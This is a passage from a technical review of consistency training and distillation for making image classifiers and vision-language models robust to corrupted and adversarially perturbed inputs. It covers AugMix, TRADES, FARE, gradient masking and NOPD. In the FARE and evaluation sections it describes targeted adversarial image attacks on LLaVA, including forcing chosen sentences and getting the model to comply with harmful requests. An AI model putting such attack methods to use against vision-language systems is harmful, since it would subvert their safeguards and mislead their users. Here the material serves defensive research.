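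Alexis and colleagues trained the students for 25 epochs on about 130,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned each one on labeled pictures with the same corruption. They compared this with two alternatives. One was to fine-tune the same DINO network directly on labeled corrupted pictures. The other was an earlier method that starts from CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, and trains a student to produce vectors close to the teacher's vector for the same picture and far from those for other pictures. The figures are percentages of held-out pictures classified correctly.

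| Corruption | Labels only | Earlier CLIP method | Frozen-teacher student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels missing | 82.90 | 86.27 | 85.41 |
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.26 | 83.92 | 81.94 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 87.48 | 83.04 | 88.77 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 82.56 | 77.49 | 84.64 |
| Blur, standard deviation 5 pixels | 87.46 | 84.72 | 89.11 |
| Blur, standard deviation 9 pixels | 80.08 | 78.68 | 83.94 |

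The student beat the network trained on labels alone by 1.3 to 3.9 points, and the gain was larger at the higher severity for each type of corruption. Both networks used the same labels, but the student had already trained for 25 epochs before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from that extra training on corrupted images. The comparison with the CLIP method is harder to interpret because the starting networks also differ.

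The gains were much larger on some other data sets. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 training pictures, the student reached 90.99% with 90% of the pixels missing, compared with 69.51% for training on labels alone. On microscope images of possible tumours with the same corruption, the student reached 76.03%, compared with 56.20% for training on labels alone.

This approach needs a clean version of every training picture. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with only noisy pictures. They first train a denoiser, a network that removes noise, without clean examples. They then train DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on the denoised pictures and continue on the noisy originals. During training on the originals, a teacher receives the denoised version of each picture, and an additional loss keeps the student's output on the noisy version close to the teacher's. The finished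 network takes noisy pictures directly, without the denoiser.

When the noise was almost as strong as the image, this method improved accuracy by 4.8% over DINOv2 trained directly on noisy images. That figure comes from a simple classifier trained on the network's outputs, so it isn't comparable with the table above. The teacher's target here can only be as good as the denoiser, because any detail the denoiser removes or wrongly adds affects what the student learns.

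### Corruptions absent from training

Alexis and colleagues train a separate student for each type of corruption. Their students also beat the networks trained only on labels when the noise, blur or masking was more severe than in training, though the accuracy of both fell. But choosing the right student requires knowing the type of corruption in advance. Alexis and colleagues leave mixed and unknown corruptions to future work.

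This problem can be severe in labelled training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained each network from scratch to sort pictures with one type of distortion into 16 everyday categories. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other.

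Training on more distortions did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight types of image at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks handled everything they had trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where chance is about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. (*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses their pictures and human data to compare the errors of people and networks.)

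Replacing the labels with a frozen teacher doesn't remove the cause, because the consistency loss measures the student only on the corruptions used in training. It doesn't penalise a solution that works for only one type of noise. A pretrained student may generalise better than the networks in this experiment, which started from random weights.

#### Why AugMix mixes corruptions

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to stop networks from memorising particular corruptions by making the training pictures much more varied. Applying many edits in a row gives variety, but it soon produces pictures that no longer resemble the original. AugMix instead applies several short chains of edits to separate copies and blends the results:

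$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Each chain contains one to three random edits, such as a rotation or a shift. The blending weights $w_i$ add up to one, and both the weights and $m$ are drawn at random for every picture. If $m = 0.4$, the original picture contributes 40% of the blend directly, so its content usually remains visible.

The network processes the original image and two different blends. It learns to predict the original's label and to minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence among its three outputs. There is no frozen copy, and the loss can change the output on the clean image as well as those on the blends.

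Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test set with 15 corruptions, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, artificial weather and compression. Typical networks misclassified 22% of the clean test pictures and 64% of the corrupted ones. The usual score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network, so that easy and hard corruptions count more equally. AugMix lowered this score from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%.

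Much of the benefit came from the blended pictures alone. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the error was 26.9% with standard training, 13.1% with blended pictures but no consistency loss, and 11.2% with both.

#### How new were the test corruptions?

To keep the test corruptions unseen, Hendrycks and colleagues removed any edits that overlapped with ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this is not enough. For example, blending several shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks like motion blur, so a network can train on near-blurred images even though the list of edits doesn't include blurring.

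They measured the similarity between training edits and test corruptions using the features of a trained image network. They averaged the change that each edit or corruption caused in these features, then calculated the distance from a test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 randomly sampled training edits. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

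They next created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error on both sets. Higher error on the new set would therefore suggest that a method had benefited from its resemblance to ImageNet-C. The table gives the plain error rates in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
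|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patches of noise | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Training with patches of noise lowered error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix kept more of its benefit, lowering error by 8.9 and 5.3 points. DeepAugment, which alters pictures by disturbing another network's internal values, lowered error further when combined with AugMix but also lost nearly half of that improvement on the new set. Five networks that did not rely mainly on altered training pictures showed no consistent rise in error.

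Results also vary widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. AugMix cut the error on one type of noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but only from 76.7% to 76.4% on a pattern of dark sparkles. These networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a current model would lose.

More encouragingly, Mintun and colleagues found that when they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random pixels replaced by extreme values), the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training pictures fell almost to zero. Each corruption may therefore need only a small share of the training data, so training one student to handle many corruptions looks feasible. Mintun and colleagues also recommend reserving some types of corruption for the final test, as with test pictures, because engineers can otherwise end up adjusting the training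 to the benchmark's few corruptions.

### Changes chosen to do the most harm

An adversarial change is a small change to the input, calculated to make the network fail. Random noise rarely exposes a network's weaknesses, but an attacker can search for them. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, for example, each value can change by at most four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

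Changes chosen by an attacker can affect a network's output far more than random changes of the same size. Suppose a network's score is the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by $+w$ or $-w$. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically changes by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\varepsilon w$. An attacker who picks the right sign for every value changes the score by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon w$, which is 388 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes to many pixels can add up in the same way, so a network that tolerates random noise may still fail under an attack with smaller changes.

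To train against such changes, the engineer replaces the random corruption with a search for the worst one. With a teacher output $p(x)$ and a student output $q(x')$, the loss for one picture becomes

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

The notation under the maximum is the limit on each pixel's change. This search is called the inner maximisation, because it happens inside each training step, before the student's weights change. No practical method finds the exact maximum for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name moves uphill here:

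$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x'} L$ gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss $L$. The update moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves back any value that has changed by more than the limit $\varepsilon$. A common choice is ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

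With a consistency loss, the search must start away from the clean picture, such as at a random point within the limit. If the student is still identical to the teacher, the loss at the clean picture is zero. This is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the search has no direction to follow. Virtual adversarial training, described earlier, uses a similar search.

The search takes a lot of computation because each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. It also helps little with ordinary corruptions. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix reached 12.5%. Adversarial training also raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%.

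#### TRADES and the cost to clean accuracy

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean pictures that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can make it get wrong. If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 clean pictures and an attacker can make it misclassify another 30, the error under attack is 45%.

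Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the form given in a later paper, *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), the loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

$$L_{\text{label}}(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

The first term trains the network to classify the clean picture correctly. The second is a consistency loss between the predictions for the clean and attacked pictures, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Both predictions come from the network's current parameters, so training can also reduce the second term by making the clean prediction less certain. The first term counteracts this. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stability relative to accuracy on clean pictures.

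*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a variant closer to the frozen-copy method. On unlabelled pictures, a fixed, normally trained network supplies the target. The student is trained with a reverse KL loss to match that network's predictions on both the clean picture and the attacked one.

An averaged teacher can also help. Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave it clean images and gave the student attacked ones, while also training the student on labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 4 points under a ten-step PGD attack and by 3.79 points under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

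Whether a consistency loss helps can depend on which pictures it uses. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) added such a loss to labelled adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They compared the network's outputs on two randomly altered versions of each picture.

| Consistency loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|
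| None | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Between two unattacked versions | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| Between two attacked versions | 86.45% | 56.38% |

In Tack and colleagues' experiment, matching the unattacked versions improved clean accuracy but made the network easier to attack. Attacking only one of the two versions also lowered accuracy under attack, to 53.20%. Zhang, Gao and colleagues also attacked only one side, and their result seems to conflict with this one. However, their teacher had averaged weights, while Tack and colleagues passed both versions through the same network.

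Adversarially trained networks can also be vulnerable to types of attack that were absent from training. A network trained with TRADES on attacks that limit the change to each pixel had only 29.58% accuracy under an attack that limits the total change. Adding Tack and colleagues' loss, which compares attacked versions of an image, raised this to 48.32%, even though training still used only the first type of attack.

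### FARE: keeping CLIP's outputs in place under attack

CLIP's image encoder turns pictures into vectors, and its text encoder does the same for captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can do this for classes that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also use CLIP's image encoder as their first stage, so a weakness in it can affect all of them.

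Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, protect the encoder with a method called FARE. They keep a frozen copy $\phi_T$ of the original and train the student $\phi_S$ on

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\|\phi_S(x') - \phi_T(x)\|^2$$

This needs no labels or captions. It also has an advantage over training only on blurred pictures, because a low maximum guarantees that the student still treats the clean picture $x$ almost as it did before. The clean picture is itself one of the allowed choices for $x'$, so the true maximum is never smaller than the student's change on $x$. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in the image vector can cause only a small change in its similarity to any caption. If the vector moves by 10% of its original length, the similarity (on a scale from −1 to 1) changes by at most 0.2.

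Keeping the original vectors matters because other models already depend on them. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP with ImageNet labels on adversarially altered images, so it controls how similar images are to the names of ImageNet classes but not to other phrases. It also ignores the length of the vectors, even though the vision-language models use it.

FARE's training ran for two epochs on ImageNet pictures and took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 13 other data sets, with results under attack in the last two columns.

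| Image encoder | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | $\varepsilon = 4/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both training strengths. TeCoA did better on ImageNet itself, where it had trained with the correct labels. At the larger training strength and $\varepsilon = 4/255$, TeCoA scored 44.3% there and FARE scored 33.3%.

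The average also obscures a serious loss on satellite images, where FARE training at 4/255 reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. Matching the frozen copy on ImageNet photographs does not guarantee that the model will match it on images that look very different.

Schlarmann and colleagues then put the encoder into LLaVA, a vision-language model, without retraining the rest. They calculated image changes meant to make LLaVA produce one of six chosen sentences, including "Sell your stocks". At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the attack worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE trained at the same strength.

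Less specific attacks still lowered scores a lot. Across four captioning and question-answering tests, LLaVA with the FARE encoder averaged 65.0 on clean pictures and 26.3 under attack, compared with 76.2 and 1.0 with the original encoder. The FARE encoder also lowered LLaVA's score from 84.5 to 76.3 on a test of whether an object is present in a clean picture.

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that images altered to fool one version of CLIP often do not fool a version with a different architecture. They therefore use the second version, frozen, as the teacher for the first, rather than a copy of the first. In its main stage, their method gives both networks the attacked image, because an attack aimed at the student usually doesn't change the teacher's answer.

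This training alone lowered the student's accuracy on clean images, from 75% to 61% on a set of food photographs. To limit this loss, Fu and colleagues begin with a slower stage in which the teacher sees the clean picture. They later blend the weights from that stage back into the student. They report higher accuracy than other methods on both clean and attacked images across 15 data sets.

The teacher in this method resists the adversarial images because the attack was aimed at another network. It is not robust in itself, and an attack aimed at it would probably succeed. The student therefore needs to be tested with attacks computed for its own final weights.

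### Robustness that disappears under a stronger attack

An attack can show that the network fails on certain pictures, but when it finds no harmful change to a picture, one may still exist. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack.

The best-known example is *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which added a consistency loss that makes a network's logits on a clean picture and an attacked version similar. The paper reported that accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result at the time. A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested a network trained with this method against the type of attack it was meant to resist, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. The network classified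 only 0.6% of the pictures correctly.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* also reported that making the logits of pairs of clean pictures similar seemed to improve robustness, even without any attacks during training. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), penalising large logits seemed to do the same, also without training on attacked pictures. The likely explanation, given in the title of *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), is that such methods can fool the attacks used to test the network, which makes it look more robust than it is.

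#### How a loss surface can hide a weakness

At each step, PGD uses only the slope of the loss at its current position, so it can miss a nearby point of high loss if the slope is zero or leads elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues studied this by plotting the loss around individual pictures, along with the paths of their attacks.

Multiplying a network's logits by a large number can flatten the loss surface. The fox classifier from the earlier sections assigns a clean picture probabilities of 0.70 for fox and 0.29 for dog, so the fox logit is 0.88 higher. If all the logits are multiplied by 1,000, the network still picks the same class for every possible picture, so every change that used to fool it still does. But the gap between fox and dog grows to about 880, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $e^{-880}$ to zero. The output becomes exactly (1, 0, 0). The gradient of the usual labelled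 loss is then exactly zero for every pixel, so PGD doesn't move. A test would show a large gain in robustness, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

A bumpy surface causes a different failure. The slopes are large, but they lead the search to a small local peak, where it gets stuck. A harmful change may still exist elsewhere within the limit, where a longer search or another starting point would find it.

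Training can unintentionally produce loss surfaces that are hard to search. The inner maximisation is meant to find the worst change to the picture, but the training loss uses only the worst change that a short search finds. The student can lower this loss by becoming stable or by making harmful changes harder to find, and the second may be easier when the attack is weak. A frozen teacher doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the target on the clean picture but not the shape of the student's loss around it.

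#### Testing with attacks

The simplest way to check a robustness test is to make the attack stronger until its success rate stops rising. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often than attacks with 10,000. A test that stopped at 500 steps would have made the models look safer than they were. Starting the attack from several random points helps for the same reason when the loss surface is bumpy.

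A sound test also uses more than one loss. In the example with the multiplied logits, the labelled loss gives no useful gradient, but an attack that tries to shrink the gap between the fox and dog logits still gets one. AutoAttack combines several searches, including one that doesn't use gradients. Tack and colleagues report results for AutoAttack, PGD and another attack. An evaluator should also adapt the attack to the defence. For example, if the network blurs its input first, the attack has to account for the blurring.

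A gradient attack should reduce accuracy more than random noise with the same limit on how much the image can change, and at least as much as images made to fool a different network. Accuracy should fall almost to zero when the limit is very large, because the attacker can then replace the entire image. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably broken.

Passing adversarial tests does not prove that a model is robust. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports inflated robustness results for TRADES, which was introduced five years earlier. Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether adversarial images could make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the strongest images, it complied with 36 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 23 of 40 using FARE. They warn that this test may be too optimistic. It used only one type of attack, and researchers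 are still developing better ones.

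## Models that generate text

A language model's distribution for each token of its answer depends on both the input and the answer so far. A fair comparison requires the teacher and the student to have the same preceding text, so the engineer has to choose which answer to use. It can be one the teacher wrote from the clean input, a reference answer from a data set, or one the student has just written from the corrupted input, which is called on-policy training.

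### From tokens to whole answers

Let $y_t$ be the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the text before it. The teacher's distribution $p$ depends on the clean input and the student's distribution $q$ on the corrupted one. A whole answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

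Averaging over the teacher's answers turns the left side into the forward KL between whole answers. On the right, averaging over the next token while the preceding text stays fixed gives the forward KL at that position. The result is the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Averaging over the student's answers gives the same rule for reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the only exact pairings are forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. The other combinations are usable losses, but they don't add up to a KL divergence between whole answers. Neither does a loss computed on reference answers, unless those answers follow one of the two models' distributions.

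Suppose an answer names an animal and then its colour. The teacher, which is given the clean picture, starts with "fox" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time. The student, which is given a blurred picture, starts with "fox" 10% of the time and "dog" 90% of the time. After "fox", both models give the same probabilities for the colour. After "dog", the teacher gives "red" and "grey" equal probability, while the student gives "grey" a probability of 90%.

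| Preceding text | Sum of forward KLs | Sum of reverse KLs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 1.81 (equals the whole-answer KL) | 1.79 |
| Student's | 2.22 | 2.09 (equals the whole-answer KL) |

The two models disagree about the colour only after "dog". The student writes "dog" nine times out of ten, so this disagreement counts heavily when training uses the student's text and hardly at all when it uses the teacher's. The main argument for on-policy training is that it corrects the student in the situations its own answers lead to. The teacher's text can also reveal the answer. Once it contains "fox", the student can predict many later tokens without using the blurred picture.

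In practice, the link to whole answers is looser than the chain rule suggests. Many implementations divide the sum by the answer's length, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one. They also treat the student's text as fixed when they compute gradients, although a change in the weights would change what the student writes. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) derives the full gradient for whole-answer reverse KL. It scores each possible token $v$ by

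$$\log\frac{p(v\mid y_{<t})}{q(v\mid y_{<t})} - R(v)$$

where $R(v)$ is the reverse KL that the student can expect over the rest of the answer after writing $v$. The usual token-by-token update leaves out $R(v)$. In the example, the usual gradient on the logit for "fox" as the first word is −0.40, while the full gradient is −0.43, because starting with "fox" also avoids the disagreement about colour. The difference can be larger in long answers, where one early token affects hundreds of later ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls the token-level teacher myopic for this reason.

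#### How much the choice of text matters

Piskorz and colleagues tested text written by the student or the teacher with both forward and reverse KL. They trained one-billion-parameter Llama students to match eight-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with three runs per setting. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy varied more with the direction of the KL than with the text. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% with either text and at both learning rates, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%.

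They attribute this to the bounded gradients of forward KL, which mean that a small change in the text changes the update only slightly. Reverse KL has unbounded gradients and did best on text that the student favoured.

However, on a harder version of the arithmetic task, with four numbers instead of three, students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher with either direction of the loss. In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Most students started answering in Spanish too, but the one trained with reverse KL on its own text mostly kept to English. This could matter for training on corrupted inputs, where the aim is usually to change how a model reads its input without changing how it writes.

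One of their runs suggests that a small consistency loss doesn't always mean training is going well. The student was trained with forward KL on its own text and began to write near-random text. The teacher could not predict how such text would continue, so both models were almost equally unsure, and the loss became small within 10 to 20 steps. The student later recovered. These students learned from larger teachers on intact inputs, and most of the answers were only about a hundred tokens long, so the results may not apply to a model trained on corrupted inputs to match a frozen copy of itself.

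### Reverse KL as a reward for each token

Reverse KL on the student's own text has the same form as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Differentiating the reverse KL at one position with respect to the student's weights gives

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v \nabla q_v\left(\log\frac{q_v}{p_v} + 1\right)$$

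The "+1" again contributes nothing. Since $\nabla q_v = q_v \nabla \log q_v$, a step downhill follows

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,\nabla\log q_v\right]$$

This is the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning, with $\log(p_v/q_v)$ as the reward for writing token $v$. *AVSD* (2026), a method that combines several teachers, derives the same expression. For the fox picture from the earlier sections, the reward is +1.95 for "fox", +1.06 for "dog" and −4.38 for "truck". Its average over the student's own choices is −3.20, the negative of the reverse KL.

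Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward per answer, after a program has checked the result. This method gives every token its own reward and doesn't require checking the answer. But the reward measures only whether the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token, so a wrong answer scores well if the teacher favours it.

An implementation can compute this average exactly over the whole vocabulary, or estimate it using only the token that the student wrote. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the single-token version is right on average. However, it is noisier. In the fox example, 80% of updates would use only the −4.38 for "truck" and carry no direct information about "fox" or "dog". If another model wrote the text, the single-token version also needs a correction for the difference between the two models' probabilities, as *Distillation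 Traps and Guards* (2026) explains.

### A noisy student and its own clean view

*Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies all this to corrupted pictures. The method, NOPD, uses one model in both roles. The student receives a question and a corrupted picture and writes an answer. The same model then receives the question, the clean picture and the student's answer, and gives a distribution for every token position. It doesn't write an answer of its own. The loss is

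$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,]\big)$$

where sg marks the stop-gradient, which the paper adds to prevent collapse. The teacher is synchronised.

For each picture, the training program picks one of three corruptions at random:

- *Noise.* Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
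- *Lower resolution.* A reduction by a factor of 2 or 4, which also gives the model fewer image tokens to process.
- *Gamma transformation.* A change in brightness and contrast that raises every pixel value to a power between 0.5 and 2.

The main experiment used 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams from the Geometry3K dataset, without their answers. Training took 100 steps of 32 problems each, or about one and a half passes through the data, with one generated answer of at most 2,048 tokens per problem.

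The paper compares NOPD with four methods that also need a larger model or the correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate answers written by a much larger model. Ordinary distillation trains it to match the larger model's probabilities on text the student didn't write, while on-policy distillation uses the student's own text. Reinforcement learning uses the correct answers to compute its reward. The figures are percentage accuracies. MathVista is a broader set of mathematical questions about pictures.

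| Training | Qwen3.5-2B, Geometry3K | Qwen3.5-2B, MathVista | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Geometry3K | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 76.1 | 35.4 | 68.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 | 74.8 | 38.8 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary distillation | 74.0 | 75.4 | 39.1 | 70.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.4 | 79.3 | 52.1 | 72.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.2 | 78.7 | 54.8 | 73.1 |
| NOPD | 78.0 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 75.8 |

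NOPD roughly matched the two strongest alternatives without using a larger model or correct answers. It came first on five of the six test sets with the 7-billion-parameter model and on two with the smaller one. It also did better than a method that shows the teacher a worked solution and leaves the student's picture intact. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, that method raised the smaller model's score from 50.3 to 50.5, while NOPD raised it to 54.7.

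A larger experiment used about 129,000 questions, three models and 12 test sets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained an average of 5.6 points across the test sets, and the two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gained 2.3 and 1.6. Part of the 5.6-point gain probably comes from the way the untrained model answered the tests. On MMMU, the easier version of MMMU-Pro, the untrained model scored 58.6 in the small experiment but 51.3 in the large one, where the trained model scored 58.1. The 58.6 was the better of two scores obtained with different prompts.

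#### Which corruptions helped

Every type of corruption improved the two-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K. Noise was the most useful single type, raising accuracy from 73.2% to 77.1%, and mixing all three types gave 78.0%.

Without any corruption, the score stayed close to 73.2%, ranging from 73.0% to 73.6% depending on the temperature at which the student generated its answers. This is expected, because clean pictures produce no loss with a synchronised teacher. The small differences therefore give a rough idea of how much the test score fluctuates, and the gain of nearly five points is much larger than that.

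Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of corruptions in *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation*, using a very similar method with an averaged teacher. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and measured its average accuracy on six tests of fine visual detail, where the original model scored 70.6%. Reducing the resolution to between 30% and 60% gave 75.7%, and covering parts of the picture gave 72.4%. Cropping gave 71.5% at its mildest, but accuracy fell to 68.8% and then 67.4% with stronger crops, which can remove the object the question is about.

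They also report that moderate corruption worked best. The evidence is fairly clear for blur, where the score rose from 74.2% to 75.7% and then fell to 75.1% as the blur got stronger. For resolution, the scores at the three strengths were 75.3%, 75.7% and 75.1%, which are too close to show a peak.

#### The teacher's weights and the direction of the loss

The NOPD paper varied one setting at a time and tested Qwen3.5-2B on MathVista. The three scores of 80.4 in the table with a 2,048-token limit all come from the same default run.

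| Setting | Choice | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Original model | 76.1 |
| Teacher's weights | Frozen | 76.9 |
| | Averaged ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 79.1 |
| | Synchronised (default) | 80.4 |
| Divergence | Forward KL | 78.1 |
| | Jensen–Shannon | 79.8 |
| | Reverse KL (default) | 80.4 |
| Tokens compared at each position | Only the one written | 79.1 |
| | Whole vocabulary (default) | 80.4 |

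The student with a frozen teacher gained only 0.8 points on MathVista, from 76.1% to 76.9%, while the student with a synchronised teacher gained 4.3. The paper's explanation is that the student improves during training and so becomes a better teacher. But MathVista's pictures are clean, so a student that matched its frozen teacher exactly would still score 76.1%. For an engineer who only wants the model to cope with damaged pictures without getting worse on clean ones, 76.9% is a good result.

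A frozen teacher did far better in the experiments by Li, Liang and colleagues. Its student scored 75.95%, compared with 76.35% for the student of an averaged teacher and 70.68% for the original model, so it achieved 93% of the gain from averaging. The 0.4-point gap means little, because changing the speed of the averaging moved the score by up to 0.8 points in no consistent direction. They didn't test a synchronised teacher.

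A student can beat its frozen teacher on clean pictures by five points. Training on low-resolution pictures may help the student find tiny details in full-resolution ones, which these tests require, but no experiment has isolated the cause. The two studies used different model sizes, questions and losses, so they don't show why freezing the teacher lowered scores much more in one than in the other.

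The synchronised teacher's good result also contrasts with the chemistry experiment by Guo and colleagues, where such a teacher failed within 16 steps. Their teacher had extra information about the task, while NOPD's teacher has only a better image. This may make the targets from NOPD's teacher less extreme, though that is a guess.

The two studies of corrupted images agree more closely on the direction of KL divergence, with forward KL performing worst in both. Li, Liang and colleagues got 76.05% with Jensen–Shannon, 75.49% with reverse KL and 74.74% with forward KL. They argue that forward KL pushes the student to reproduce details that corruption has removed from its image, while reverse KL lets it ignore some of the teacher's lower-probability predictions.

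How the models generated their test answers may partly explain the gap between reverse and forward KL. Forward KL tends to leave a student less certain, and a less certain model makes more mistakes when its tokens are drawn at random. The NOPD paper sampled Qwen3.5-2B's test answers from the model's unadjusted probabilities (temperature 1) and found a gap of 2.3 points. Li, Liang and colleagues always took the most likely token, and their gap was 0.75 points. This fits the explanation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

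These results don't overturn the earlier advice to prefer forward KL for a classifier under severe corruption. That advice was about getting accurate probabilities on images too corrupted to show the correct class, and neither study measured whether probabilities were accurate on such images.

The NOPD table is weak evidence for any general rule because it covers one small model on one test set, with a single score per setting. MathVista's standard test has 1,000 questions, so the 0.6-point gap between Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL is about six questions. Every default in the table was the best option on this test, and MathVista is also one of the paper's main results. If the researchers chose the defaults by these scores, the 80.4% is slightly too high. The 3.5-point gap between frozen and synchronised teachers is harder to dismiss, but it still needs to be confirmed with repeated runs and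 other models.

#### No test on corrupted pictures

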